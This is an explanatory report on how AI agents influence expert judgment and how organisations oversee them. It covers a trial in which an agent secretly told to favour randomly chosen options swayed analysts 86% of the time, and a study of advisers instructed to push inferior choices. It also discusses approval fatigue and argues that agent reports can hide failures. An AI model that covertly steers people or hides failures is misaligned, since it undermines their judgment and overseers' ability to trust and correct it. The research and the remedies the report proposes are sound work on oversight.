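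Reviewers may also need to know things that the finished work does not show. After interviewing 17 scientists for *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* (2026), the research institute Ai2 concluded that researchers may need to know which sources an agent left out, whether it followed the method they asked for, and what information it accessed.

Anthropic had a model read usage transcripts and estimated that users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, and about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which commands to run. This suggests that people still make the important decisions, but a transcript may not show whose idea a decision was. A user who approves the agent's suggestion may appear to have made the choice herself.

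### A trial that set the agent's preferences by coin flip

In October 2026, Anthropic published a randomised trial of how much AI agents influence experts' decisions. The company's summary, *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), describes the usual assumption that the agent does the work while the expert still makes the decisions that matter. To test this assumption, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 practitioners of causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, to analyse a dataset with Claude Code and recommend a policy (*Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, 2026).

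新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the task, which used data about a fictional farming cooperative that offered its members a paid advisory service. About 40% of the farms had enrolled. The board wanted to expand the service if it raised productivity by about 3% to 4% and stop it otherwise, but had not defined productivity. Participants had to make four analytical decisions, each of which could change the estimate by several percentage points.

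For each participant and decision, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to raise that option when the analysis reached the decision and to make the best case for it that the data supported. It was not allowed to lie, invent data or hide unwelcome results, and it could change its position if the evidence clearly contradicted it. Participants did not know any of this.

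| Decision | The two options | Participants who chose the option the agent favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| Weighting | Count every farm equally, or give larger producers more weight | 90% |
| Method of comparison | Compare how farms changed over time, or compare their levels with statistical adjustments | 82% |
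| Farms covered | Enrolled farms only, or the whole membership | 81% |

Across the four decisions, participants chose the agent's preferred option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. They were therefore 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent preferred it than when it preferred the alternative (86% − 14%; 95% confidence interval 60 to 83). If nobody deliberately did the opposite of what the agent suggested, the coin flip that set the agent's preference determined about 72 of every 100 decisions. In the other 28, participants would have made the same choice either way, and half of those choices matched the agent's preference by chance.

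In 38 decisions, a participant had already stated a preference when the agent gave its own. Participants changed their minds 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them and 6% of the time when it agreed. One participant had spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing an analysis plan, then accepted the agent's recommendation to change two of the decisions in the plan.

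The agent's stated preference had a smaller and less certain effect on the final recommendation. When the agent favoured expanding the service, 54% of participants recommended expansion, compared with 36% when it favoured stopping. The estimated effect was 17 points (p = 0.069), so a difference at least this large would arise about 7% of the time if the agent's preference had no effect. The researchers also tested whether the agent led people to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate. That effect was 23 points, but the evidence for it was no stronger (p = 0.110).

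By that stage, however, the earlier decisions had largely determined the recommendation, because participants already had an estimate that was either above or below the board's threshold. In an exploratory analysis, the four coin flips for the analytical decisions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or stop, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. An organisation that checks only whether the recommendation follows from the estimate would therefore miss most of the agent's influence.

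Participants' own accounts would not have revealed it either. When asked afterwards to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Participants who followed the agent on all four decisions were about as confident in their conclusions (71 out of 100) as those who departed from it at least once (73).

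Participants were asked why they had chosen one option over the other, so those who didn't mention the AI agent were not necessarily being dishonest. People may also be unaware of what has influenced them. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with manipulated prices. The estate agents anchored on those prices as heavily as students did but, unlike the students, largely denied it. A hospital that relies on staff to disclose how an AI influenced them should expect many honest but incomplete answers.

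### How far the trial can be trusted

The researchers registered their analysis plan before most participants had started, but after the first 17 had, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the study. Late registration leaves some room to choose an analysis that suits the early results. This is unlikely to explain a 72-point effect on randomly assigned preferences, but it is another reason for caution about the borderline result on the final recommendation.

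The trial used one task with synthetic data, and participants knew the statistical methods but were new to the subject. Just under a third had at most two years of professional experience in analysis. A specialist in farm economics might have had firmer views about how to measure productivity. However, IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese report, says that none of the following reliably reduced the effect: research experience, education, self-rated expertise or trust in AI.

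The researchers had also told the agent to take a side, which probably made it a stronger advocate than an ordinary agent. The result shows how much an agent can sway experts with honest arguments, but the effect could be smaller in daily work.

Eleven other analysts chose to do the task without AI. According to 新智元, 6 of them made serious errors in method or code that invalidated their results, compared with 3 of the 50 who used the agent. Their median time was 90 minutes, compared with 65 for those who used the agent. Because the analysts chose whether to use AI, the two groups may have differed in skill or in how seriously they took the task. With only 11 people, the true error rate for analysts like them could be anywhere from about 23% to 83%. Still, the comparison doesn't support banning agents as a solution, and a ban might replace defensible but unexamined choices with outright mistakes.

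### Deference and persuasion

Participants may have followed the agent because they found its reasons convincing, and it seems unfair to criticise someone for following a good argument. The agent's case was honest, and following the agent was not overreliance, since neither option was wrong. An analyst working alone also has to pick an option, perhaps only because she used it last time.

Participants may well have been persuaded, but by a one-sided case. The reasons for each option were the same however the coin fell, so if participants had weighed both options, their own priorities would have decided most of the outcomes and the coin would have had little effect. Instead, many would have chosen the opposite option if the coin had landed the other way. KIberblick reports that the agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose differently. In 39% of the decisions, participants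 neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants were persuaded or just went along. Repeating the agent's arguments fits both explanations, since participants who went along would still need something to write when asked for reasons in a questionnaire. A further experiment could help separate the two by having the agent announce, without giving a reason, that it now preferred the other option. Participants persuaded by the arguments should mostly keep their choice, while those who went along would probably switch.

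Even without settling this question, an organisation can ask the reviewer for the best reason to choose the option she rejected. If she has compared the two options, she should be able to give one. If she can't, she has probably heard the case for only one of them.

People can also be persuaded by an adviser that is working against them. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about everyday financial or emotional decisions. The researchers, Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues, had secretly told two of the three advisers to promote an inferior option. Those two advisers made people's odds of preferring that option roughly five to eight times higher. In the financial scenarios, 87% and 79% of participants still called them helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral adviser. A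 reviewer's feeling that an agent was helpful is therefore weak evidence that its arguments were sound.

### When many teams use the same agent

An agent tends to repeat the same choices even if nobody assigns it a preference. KIberblick reports that when the researchers ran the agent without one, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If ten hospitals asked the same agent whether the head-scan tool works, they might get ten matching reports and take the agreement as confirmation, although all ten reports rest on the same choices. According to IT之家, the researchers warn of such a false consensus and that reviews of AI safety could lose their independence.

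Human analysts also have habits, which may be worse than those of agents. Nate Breznau and colleagues gave 73 research teams the same data and asked whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, and the teams reached conflicting answers. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) cites a reanalysis which found that researchers' prior beliefs were a major cause of the differences, because they influenced decisions such as which survey years to include. The 2026 paper also gave two coding agents an anti-immigration belief to start from, and their average estimates hardly moved (from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations). The belief changed some of the agents' decisions, but in different directions from those of researchers who opposed immigration.

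An agent might therefore keep an analyst's politics from influencing an analysis. But when human teams disagree, readers at least learn that the answer depends on the choices made in the analysis. They would not learn this if many teams used the same agent.

### Bringing the choices into view

An organisation can tell the agent to list the judgment calls before it starts work, with at least two options for each and the best argument for each option. In *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026), the bioinformatician Stephen Turner similarly suggests giving the agent a file of standing instructions to make its choices explicit and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently.

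Listing the decisions at the start also fits an efficient way of working. MIT IDE, a research centre on the digital economy, reports that John Horton and Peyman Shahidi found it most efficient to group an agent's tasks together, with human input at the start and end. In the farming trial, though, the important decisions came in the middle. Listing them first would bring them forward to when the user is already involved. Some choices will only emerge later, for example when the agent finds that a third of the records lack a date. The agent therefore also needs an instruction to stop or to record the new choice.

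Asking for users' views first (judgment-first order) would at least ensure that they have thought about the question before the agent states its preference. KIberblick reports that the agent gave its preference first in 77% of the decisions in the trial, often to people who probably had no opinion yet. But stating a view first offers only weak protection against the agent's influence. If the agent had agreed and disagreed equally often with people who had already stated a preference, they would have ended up with its option about 77% of the time (the average of 60% and 94%), not far below the 86% for all decisions. Even that small difference may have another cause, because participants chose when to state a view.

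The most informative approach is probably to show how the result changes under other choices, which statisticians call a multiverse analysis. Suppose the hospital has decided to keep the head-scan tool only if it reduced missed bleeds by at least 20%, and the agent reports these reductions:

| | Compared with last year | Compared with a similar hospital |
|---|---|---|
| All missed bleeds | 31% | 24% |
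| Only bleeds that needed treatment | 16% | 9% |

The radiologists should focus on which bleeds to count, because that choice changes the decision in both columns, while the choice of comparison changes only the figures. They might conclude that the hospital bought the tool to prevent harm to patients, so bleeds needing no treatment should not count. If the agent had reported only the 31%, nobody would have known that the decision depended on which bleeds were counted.

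Four decisions with two options each produce 16 versions of an analysis, which an agent can usually run at little cost. The share of versions that favour a policy is not the probability that the policy is right, because some versions may address a less relevant question. The table also contains only the options that the agent or the user thought of. A reviewer should therefore ask a colleague who has not seen the analysis which choices she would expect to find.

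Finally, an organisation can reserve some stages for people. At those stages, a person must write the decision and the reasons for it without a draft from the agent. In the hospital's case, a radiologist could define which missed bleeds count before the agent opens the data. KIberblick reports that the researchers recommend a similar approach, in which teams identify the decisions that need a person's own judgment and set aside time for them. Reserving every decision would remove most of the benefit of using an agent, so it makes sense to choose those that express the organisation's values or could reverse the result.

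A person required to write the decision herself may still take it from the agent. The participants in the trial wrote their own justifications, but most used the agent's arguments. The rule is more likely to work if she writes before the agent has produced any output on the question, and if the organisation keeps her dated note to compare with the final report.

Researchers have tested two of these ideas, asking for a first answer and presenting both sides, but mainly with single pieces of advice and with mixed results. MIT IDE also mentions research by Renée Gosline in which well-placed steps that slow the user down improved outcomes with little loss of efficiency. The farming trial did not compare any of these measures. Listing decisions in advance, showing results under other choices and reserving stages for people have not been tested as ways to reduce an agent's influence on experts.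 An organisation could test them by repeating the coin flip on practice tasks. If staff match the agent's assigned preference 86% of the time under the old procedure and 60% under the new one, its influence has fallen from 72 points to 20. This measures influence on judgment calls, where nobody can calculate a catch rate. Staff should know that the practice tasks may contain such a test, because secretly steering them on real work would undermine both the work and their trust.

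### Approving an agent's requests for permission

Many agents also ask for approval before actions such as running a command or changing a file. Anthropic reported in a 2026 engineering post that Claude Code users approve 93% of these requests. The company built an automatic screening system partly because of approval fatigue, in which people who must approve many requests stop paying attention to them.

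The 93% figure alone does not show that users are careless. If 1% of requests were harmful, users who refused 7% could have stopped every harmful one. If 20% were harmful, they would have stopped at most 35% of them (7% / 20%). To find out which is closer to the truth, an organisation would have to examine a sample of approved requests and count those a careful reviewer would have refused.

Experienced users tend to stop approving actions one by one. In an earlier Anthropic study of Claude Code, new users let the agent run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when something looked wrong. This may be a better use of their attention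 if they are really watching and can undo what the agent did.

An organisation can reduce the number of approval requests by deciding in advance which actions need approval. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests a day and its user spends six seconds on each, or ten minutes in total. If the organisation lets the agent read files and run tests without asking, and this leaves only ten requests, the user can spend a minute on each in the same ten minutes. The remaining requests should cover actions that are hard to reverse, such as deleting records, sending messages outside the organisation or spending money.

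Approval requests do little to help users review an agent's judgment calls. Choosing to measure crop yield per hectare, for example, poses no danger to a computer, so a system that requests approval for risky commands would not request it for that choice. A user could consider every request carefully and still let the agent's unreviewed choices determine the conclusion.

### The argument that overseeing agents weakens the overseer

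Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents wear down the abilities people need to oversee them. In their account, an overseer has to pursue her own goal, approve actions, check whether each step is accurate and safe, and try to foresee its consequences, all at the same time. Meanwhile, the agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than she can read them.

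To keep up, the reviewer takes shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Agents can depart from their plans, and their reports can hide failures. Models' visible reasoning is also generally becoming a less complete record of their work. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend checking an agent's summary against the raw log of its actions.

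They argue that the overseer loses skill as well as attention over time, because she does less of the searching, doubting and comparing that built her expertise. She then becomes less able to recognise a bad result. This is Bainbridge's irony of automation applied to agents, and it would be most harmful in rare and difficult cases, where the overseer's skill matters most.

They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approval to train and evaluate their systems. A tired overseer may approve a plan because its explanation reads well. If developers count that approval as success, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which give the next overseer even less reason to look closely. This can happen without any developer intending it, whenever approval stops being a good measure of whether the work deserved it.

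The individual steps are plausible, but this position paper does not measure the whole process in people who oversee agents. Much of its evidence comes from older automation, chatbots and developers' own accounts of finding the work tedious. Even if the abilities of people who use agents did decline, it would take a long study to show that overseeing was the cause. The farming trial can't show this because its participants worked with the agent for only about an hour.

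Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as a longer plan unfolds. This difference is real, but experienced Claude Code users approve less and interrupt more, which looks like at least some adaptation. Whether it is good adaptation depends on whether they interrupt at the right moments, which counts of interruptions don't measure.

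Mitchell and colleagues expect better tools, such as clearer logs and explanations, to solve only part of the problem. They recommend that agents finish a logical unit of work and then present all the changes together, so that the user can judge related actions as a whole. They also recommend that software check whatever needs no human judgment. But they argue that no interface can make up for long sessions or for an overseer who lacks the necessary expertise.

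Anthropic's usage data suggest how much such a loss of expertise could affect results. The company rated how much users appeared to know about each task, and looked for sessions with firm evidence, such as passing tests, that the user's goal had been achieved. After adjusting for the type and value of the work, 15% of sessions with novices met this standard, compared with 28% to 33% of sessions with users rated intermediate or higher. Most of the gain came between novice and intermediate, so a professional might lose some of her most advanced skills without much effect on such results. However, a model assigned the ratings by reading transcripts, and a passing test doesn't show whether the professional would have noticed a questionable judgment call.

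## Giving reviewers the time, authority and legal protection to override

Reviewers sometimes notice an error and don't correct it, for reasons that training them to spot errors won't fix. They may have no time to deal with it, or find that disagreeing takes more work than agreeing. Their managers may reward speed, and they may fear blame if they override the AI and turn out to be wrong.

Employers often leave reviewers too little time to override the AI because they set quotas as if reviewers always agreed with it. Suppose a radiologist needs 4 minutes to read a head scan, plus 10 minutes to find older scans and phone the treating doctor whenever she disagrees with the tool. If she always agreed, she could read 90 scans in a six-hour shift. If she disagrees on one scan in ten, the average rises to 5 minutes and she can finish only 72. If the hospital expects 90, each override puts her another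 10 minutes behind.

Managers can also discourage overrides directly. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Advisers could override the category, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear rules on when to do so, according to the European Data Protection Supervisor's TechDispatch report *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Some local managers prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities.

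From 2016 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme used a system that compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and generated debt notices when the two differed. Employees were supposed to review the notices, but targets rewarded speed, and management cared more about how many notices employees issued than whether the notices were right. Many employees processed them without a proper check.

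Employees may put their employer's interests first even without such targets. In a European Commission study described in TechDispatch, 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending were no more likely to follow an AI's fair recommendations than its unfair ones. They tended to put the company's interests above fairness, whether or not anyone had stated those interests.

### How mock jurors judge doctors who disagree with AI

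According to *Radiologist burnout*, over 52% of respondents in a survey of breast imaging specialists named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. AI may give radiologists more reason to worry. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues ran experiments in which they asked members of the public to judge hypothetical malpractice suits, according to the Axios article *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026).

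The main study appeared in the journal NEJM AI in June 2025. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that more than 1,300 participants considered two cases, one in which a radiologist had missed a brain bleed and one in which a radiologist had missed a chest abnormality. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the problem, and whether participants learned the AI's error rate.

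In the brain bleed case, about 56% of participants sided with the patient when nobody mentioned AI, 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, and 72.9% when the AI had found it. In the chest case, which involved a missed lung cancer, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer.

These results concern doctors who disagreed with an AI that was right. A radiologist who correctly overrides a false alarm does the patient no harm, so there is usually nothing to sue over. But she can't be certain at the time whether the AI is right, so the risk of a lawsuit may influence her decision in either case.

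Bernstein suggests that jurors were harsher because people tend to think AI is always right. Jurors may also have judged, with better reason, that the miss was harder to excuse because the AI's correct flag had warned the radiologist and shown that the bleed was detectable.

When the AI had also missed the bleed, telling participants acting as jurors how often its all-clear was wrong reduced the share who sided with the patient over the radiologist from half to a third. For a radiologist who dismissed a flag, the relevant figure is the share of flags that are wrong, which can be high. Suppose 5% of scans show a bleed, and the head-scan tool flags 90% of those and 6% of the others. In 1,000 scans, it raises 45 correct flags and 57 false ones, so a radiologist who accepted every flag would be wrong about more than half of the flagged scans.

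How a radiologist uses AI can also affect how jurors judge her. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports a follow-up experiment in which 282 participants read about a radiologist who dismissed an AI's correct flag for a brain bleed. When she had read the scan once, with the AI's result in view, 74.7% sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% when she had read it first without AI and then again with it. The lower figure is close to the 56% in the earlier study when no AI was used. The experiment does not separate the effect of reading the scan twice from the effect of reading it first without AI.

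Judging an image before seeing the AI's output may therefore protect a radiologist in court even if it does not make her more accurate. A hospital could reasonably adopt this practice for that reason, but it should not assume that the practice makes patients safer.

### Experiments on treatment advice

In an earlier study, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked roughly 2,000 US adults to judge a physician who had accepted or rejected AI advice on treating ovarian cancer. The AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or one five times as high, and the patient was harmed in every scenario. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision, so a higher score means a lower risk of liability.

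*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment in the United States and Germany. It included German physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts and have no lay juries in such cases.

| Physician's decision | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German public, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 |
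|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted advice to give the standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Rejected advice to give the standard dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Accepted advice to give a nonstandard dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Rejected advice to give a nonstandard dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

All four groups were hardest on the physician who rejected advice to give the standard dose, but that physician went against both the AI and normal practice. Comparing the top and bottom rows isolates the effect of going against the AI, because the patient gets the standard dose in both and only the AI's advice differs. Americans in 2020 rated the physician 1.22 points lower for giving that dose against the AI's advice. The difference was 0.42 points in 2023 and 0.24 among German physicians, though the German result could be due to chance.

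Following normal practice may therefore not fully protect a doctor who disagrees with an AI, but the penalty looks modest in the newer data. It is unclear whether attitudes have changed since 2020, because the two US samples may have differed in other ways.

None of these experiments reproduced a trial. Participants read a short account, heard no opposing experts and did not deliberate with other jurors. Axios reports that there are few legal precedents on how AI affects malpractice liability in fields like radiology, so nobody can yet check the results against real verdicts.

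### How liability could change what doctors do

If jurors punish rejecting good advice more than accepting bad advice, a doctor can protect herself by agreeing with the AI. Alexander Stremitzer, who worked on both treatment studies, gives physicians similar advice in *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests*: "when in doubt, accept the recommendation." He adds that a doctor who strongly believes the AI is wrong should still reject its advice, because she could prevent harm. A doctor is therefore under the most pressure to accept when she has some doubt but can't prove the AI wrong.

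Bernstein also worries about defensive medicine, in which doctors order tests mainly to protect themselves. Suppose a follow-up scan costs $1,000 and would prevent harm worth $500,000 if the AI's flag is right. The scan is worth ordering only if the chance of a bleed is above 0.2%. A radiologist who puts the chance at 0.1% should dismiss the flag, but the scan costs her nothing and removes the risk of a lawsuit. If she ordered a scan for every such flag, she would appear in the override log to agree with the AI every time, while patients and insurers paid for unnecessary scans.

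Fear of liability could also lead doctors to avoid AI. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Liability Concerns* (2023) describes work by Tinglong Dai, who models how malpractice suits affect doctors' use of AI. His model predicts that doctors consult AI least when they are unsure how to treat a patient, which suggests that some could leave it unused on the cases where a second opinion would be most useful.

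The fear of disagreeing with AI may fade with experience. *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software* studied a tool that prioritises chest X-rays in Britain's National Health Service (NHS). Some radiologists were slightly wary of disagreeing with the software at first, but they soon became comfortable overriding it, partly because they had patients' histories and earlier images, which the software had no access to. NHS hospitals normally cover negligence claims against their staff, which may have made overriding the software easier than it would be for a doctor in the United States.

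### The moral crumple zone

In 2019, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Blaming whoever was nearest the machine protects the technology and the company behind it.

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while driving itself, with an employee at the wheel to take over if necessary. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) write in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* that the car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, then spent 4.1 seconds misclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. It warned the driver 0.2 seconds before impact, about as long as a person takes to react. Prosecutors charged the driver but not Uber.

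The driver was partly at fault. She had been looking down for about six seconds, allegedly at her phone, and might have seen the pedestrian if she had been watching the road. But Uber also contributed by giving her the kind of monitoring job Bainbridge warned about, and she had had nothing to do for 19 minutes. Punishing only the driver would not change the job for the next one.

The same could happen to the radiologist with a quota of 90 scans. If she misses a bleed and the hospital blames her alone, it has no reason to change the quota. Bettelheim cites Johns Hopkins researchers who found that people consistently considered physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. Medical Economics' *Are physicians at fault for AI errors?* calls this a "no-win" position because physicians must rely on tools whose workings they can't see and are still held fully responsible for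 the results.

### Who is responsible when a person and an AI decide together

How much blame a reviewer deserves depends partly on what the system lets her do. Chiodo and colleagues describe an AI system as a program that stops at certain points to consult a person, and distinguish three arrangements by what it does with her answers:

- In trivial monitoring, she can only let the program continue or stop it, as when a route planner offers a single route.
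- In an endpoint action, the program asks her one real question and her answer becomes the output, as when she chooses from several routes.
- In an involved interaction, it asks repeatedly and each answer affects what it does next, as when she and the planner work out the destination, stops and timing together.

Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction between the person and the AI because it gives the person more influence and reveals more of how the system reached its output. But it also makes blame harder to assign. A radiologist who approves a finished report has a clear part in the decision, but if she and the AI exchange twenty questions and answers, it may be impossible to say which exchange led to an error. They call this trade-off between explanation and responsibility unavoidable, which may be too strong. A hospital that keeps the full record could sometimes rerun the system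 with one answer changed and see whether the result changes.

They look to English law on asbestos for cases where nobody can identify the cause. Some workers who developed mesothelioma, a fatal cancer, had been exposed by several employers and could not prove whose asbestos had caused it. In 2006, the House of Lords made each employer liable in proportion to the exposure it was responsible for. Parliament reversed this for mesothelioma within months, letting victims claim the full amount from any one employer and leaving the employers to divide the cost. In AI cases, Parliament's rule would be better for patients, because they would not have to wait while a hospital and a developer argued over their shares.

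### What happens when professionals override real systems

Doctors often override drug alerts, which usually come from simple rules, for example about drugs that interact. A 2006 review led by Heleen van der Sijs found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of alerts. Dismissing an alert often takes one click, while following it means changing the prescription.

Many of these overrides are right, because the doctor already knows about the interaction and is monitoring the patient. In a 2018 study of intensive care, Adrian Wong and colleagues judged about 82% of overrides appropriate. But the inappropriate ones were about six times as likely to be followed by actual or potential harm from the drug. A hospital that tried to reduce all overrides would mostly be discouraging sound decisions, but it would miss the dangerous ones if it ignored overrides altogether.

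Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2023) studied US bail decisions in which judges could override an algorithm's recommendation. They found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to overreact less to striking events.

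Overrides have also prevented harm. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, an algorithm scores reports of suspected child abuse or neglect, and hotline workers decide which to investigate. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) studied a period when a technical fault produced some wrong scores. Workers were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones, although they did not know about the fault. A later study led by Hao-Fei Cheng found that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between the shares of Black and white children referred for investigation, and that workers reduced the gap to 9%.

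The successful overrides seem to have come from people who had information the system lacked, such as what a caller had said on the phone. Organisations should therefore ask reviewers what information led them to override, and look more closely at overrides based only on a different reading of the same data.

A very low override rate is as worrying as a high one. TechDispatch cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that scores the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the system's recommendation in 95% of cases. If the system were wrong in 20% of cases, the officers could have corrected at most a quarter of its errors.

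### Twelve mistaken assumptions about oversight

The European Data Protection Supervisor monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. Its report lists twelve assumptions that organisations make about human oversight, and illustrates each with a failure:

| Assumption | Where it failed |
|---|---|
| The system will meet only the conditions it was designed for | A Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky |
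| The system will hand unusual cases to a person | Babylon Health's symptom checker missed serious conditions such as heart attacks |
| Automation does not influence human judgment | Radiologists became less accurate when AI suggestions on mammograms were wrong |
| A decision is not automated if a person supervises it | Police in Durham, England, often followed an algorithm's scores for the risk of reoffending |
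| Reviewers have the authority to decide | Advisers on the UK's 2020 exam-grading algorithm had no power to change it |
| People and machines work better together | Boeing 737 MAX pilots struggled to override a system that pushed the nose down |
| Reviewers have a workable way to override | Polish employment advisers had no clear rules for doing so |
| Explanations improve oversight | Clinicians chose antidepressants less accurately when wrong advice came with simple explanations |
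| Oversight can make up for a poor system | IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended unsafe treatments, which many doctors lacked the time or knowledge to challenge |
| Reviewers know what to do | Basque judges and police had too little training to interpret risk scores for partner violence |
| Reviewers are able to do the task | Uber's test driver was distracted when the car failed |
| Reviewers have the right intentions | Robodebt employees worked to targets for volume |

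The examples show that each assumption can fail, but not how often. The assumption that oversight can make up for a poor system may be the most tempting, because adding a reviewer is quicker than improving the AI. If the head-scan tool gets 300 of 1,000 scans wrong and radiologists catch 40% of its errors, 180 wrong readings remain. TechDispatch recommends that organisations whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations apply the safeguards they would use if the system decided alone.

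### Overseeing AI as a job

Even with enough authority, professionals may dislike oversight or misunderstand what it involves. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave 12 computer scientists and psychologists with grading experience 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer.

Most reviewers started by regrading every answer and comparing their mark with the AI's, but they later judged this inefficient. Some felt useless, bored or stressed. Some were willing to finish the work in their free time because they felt responsible for any remaining errors. "Somebody should be responsible for the grade," one said, "and we can't say it is the AI."

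Participants found the work more satisfying when they looked for students whom the AI had wrongly failed. One participant who mainly lowered overgenerous marks felt bad about it. If a university lets reviewers choose what to check, they might therefore correct harsh marks more often than generous ones.

The participants then designed their own review screens. Two of the four groups removed the accept and reject buttons for individual answers, because the buttons encouraged them to regrade everything, and kept one button for finishing the task. That might suit grading, where a tutor can check a sample, but it would be risky for head scans, because the log would no longer show whether a radiologist had accepted a reading or never opened it.

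Faas and colleagues drew on these findings and research on job design to list twelve points for designers to consider. They suggest varying the cases, making reviewers' role clear, showing them what difference their corrections made and keeping the workload manageable. These aims can conflict. A count of unchecked answers, for example, gives reviewers feedback but may push them back to checking everything. The study didn't measure how many errors participants caught, so it can't show that a more satisfying job makes review more accurate.

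### What an organisation should put in place

An organisation should set the time allowed per case according to how long reviewers actually take, including when they disagree with the AI. The radiologist in the earlier example averages 5 minutes per scan when she disagrees on 10% of them and 6 minutes when she disagrees on 20%, so she completes 60 scans in a shift instead of 72. A fixed quota would therefore put the most pressure on her when the tool is performing worst. The hospital could let her pass on the remaining scans at the end of her shift, and treat a growing backlog as a possible sign of a problem with the tool.

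Overriding should take no more steps than accepting. Hospitals usually want a reason for an override so that they can learn from it, but if only overrides need a reason, a tired reviewer can save time by agreeing. Asking for the same short note either way, such as the finding that decided the case, would be fairer. The override must also take effect at once, and anyone who has already acted on the AI's output must be told about it.

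A reviewer who is unsure needs someone to ask. The hospital could name a senior radiologist for each shift, who reads the scan before hearing what the tool or the first radiologist concluded. The hospital has to plan for the staff time this takes. If it handles 400 scans a day, and radiologists disagree with the tool on 10% of them and refer a quarter of those disagreements, senior radiologists will get ten scans a day, which take 50 minutes at five minutes each. Reviewers also need a way to report repeated errors to someone who can switch the tool off.

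The hospital should promise in writing not to punish a radiologist for an override she made after a genuine check, even if it proves wrong. It can keep records of her unaided reading, her reason for overriding and the tool's error rates at that hospital, to support her if a patient sues. It should hold her equally responsible for accepting or dismissing a result without checking it.

Responsibility should follow control, so that each party answers for what it could have changed:

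| Party | What it controls | What it should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Design, testing, stated accuracy and updates | Faults it should have found, and limits it failed to disclose |
| Employer | Choice of tool, local testing, workload and escalation | Unsafe quotas, and reports of errors that it ignored |
| Reviewer | Her own reading and the record of it | Failing to look, or ignoring clear evidence when she had time to consider it |

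Contracts and staff policies can set out this division, but they don't bind a court or an injured patient. Professionals disagree about what the division should be. In a European survey that *Radiologist burnout* cites, 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to bear legal responsibility for harm involving AI, and another 41% wanted radiologists and manufacturers to share it.

*Docs want legal shield from AI errors* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the American Medical Association called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when AI products injure patients. The association also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. A complete shield would weaken doctors' incentive to check, so it would be safer to protect only those who had actually reviewed the case.

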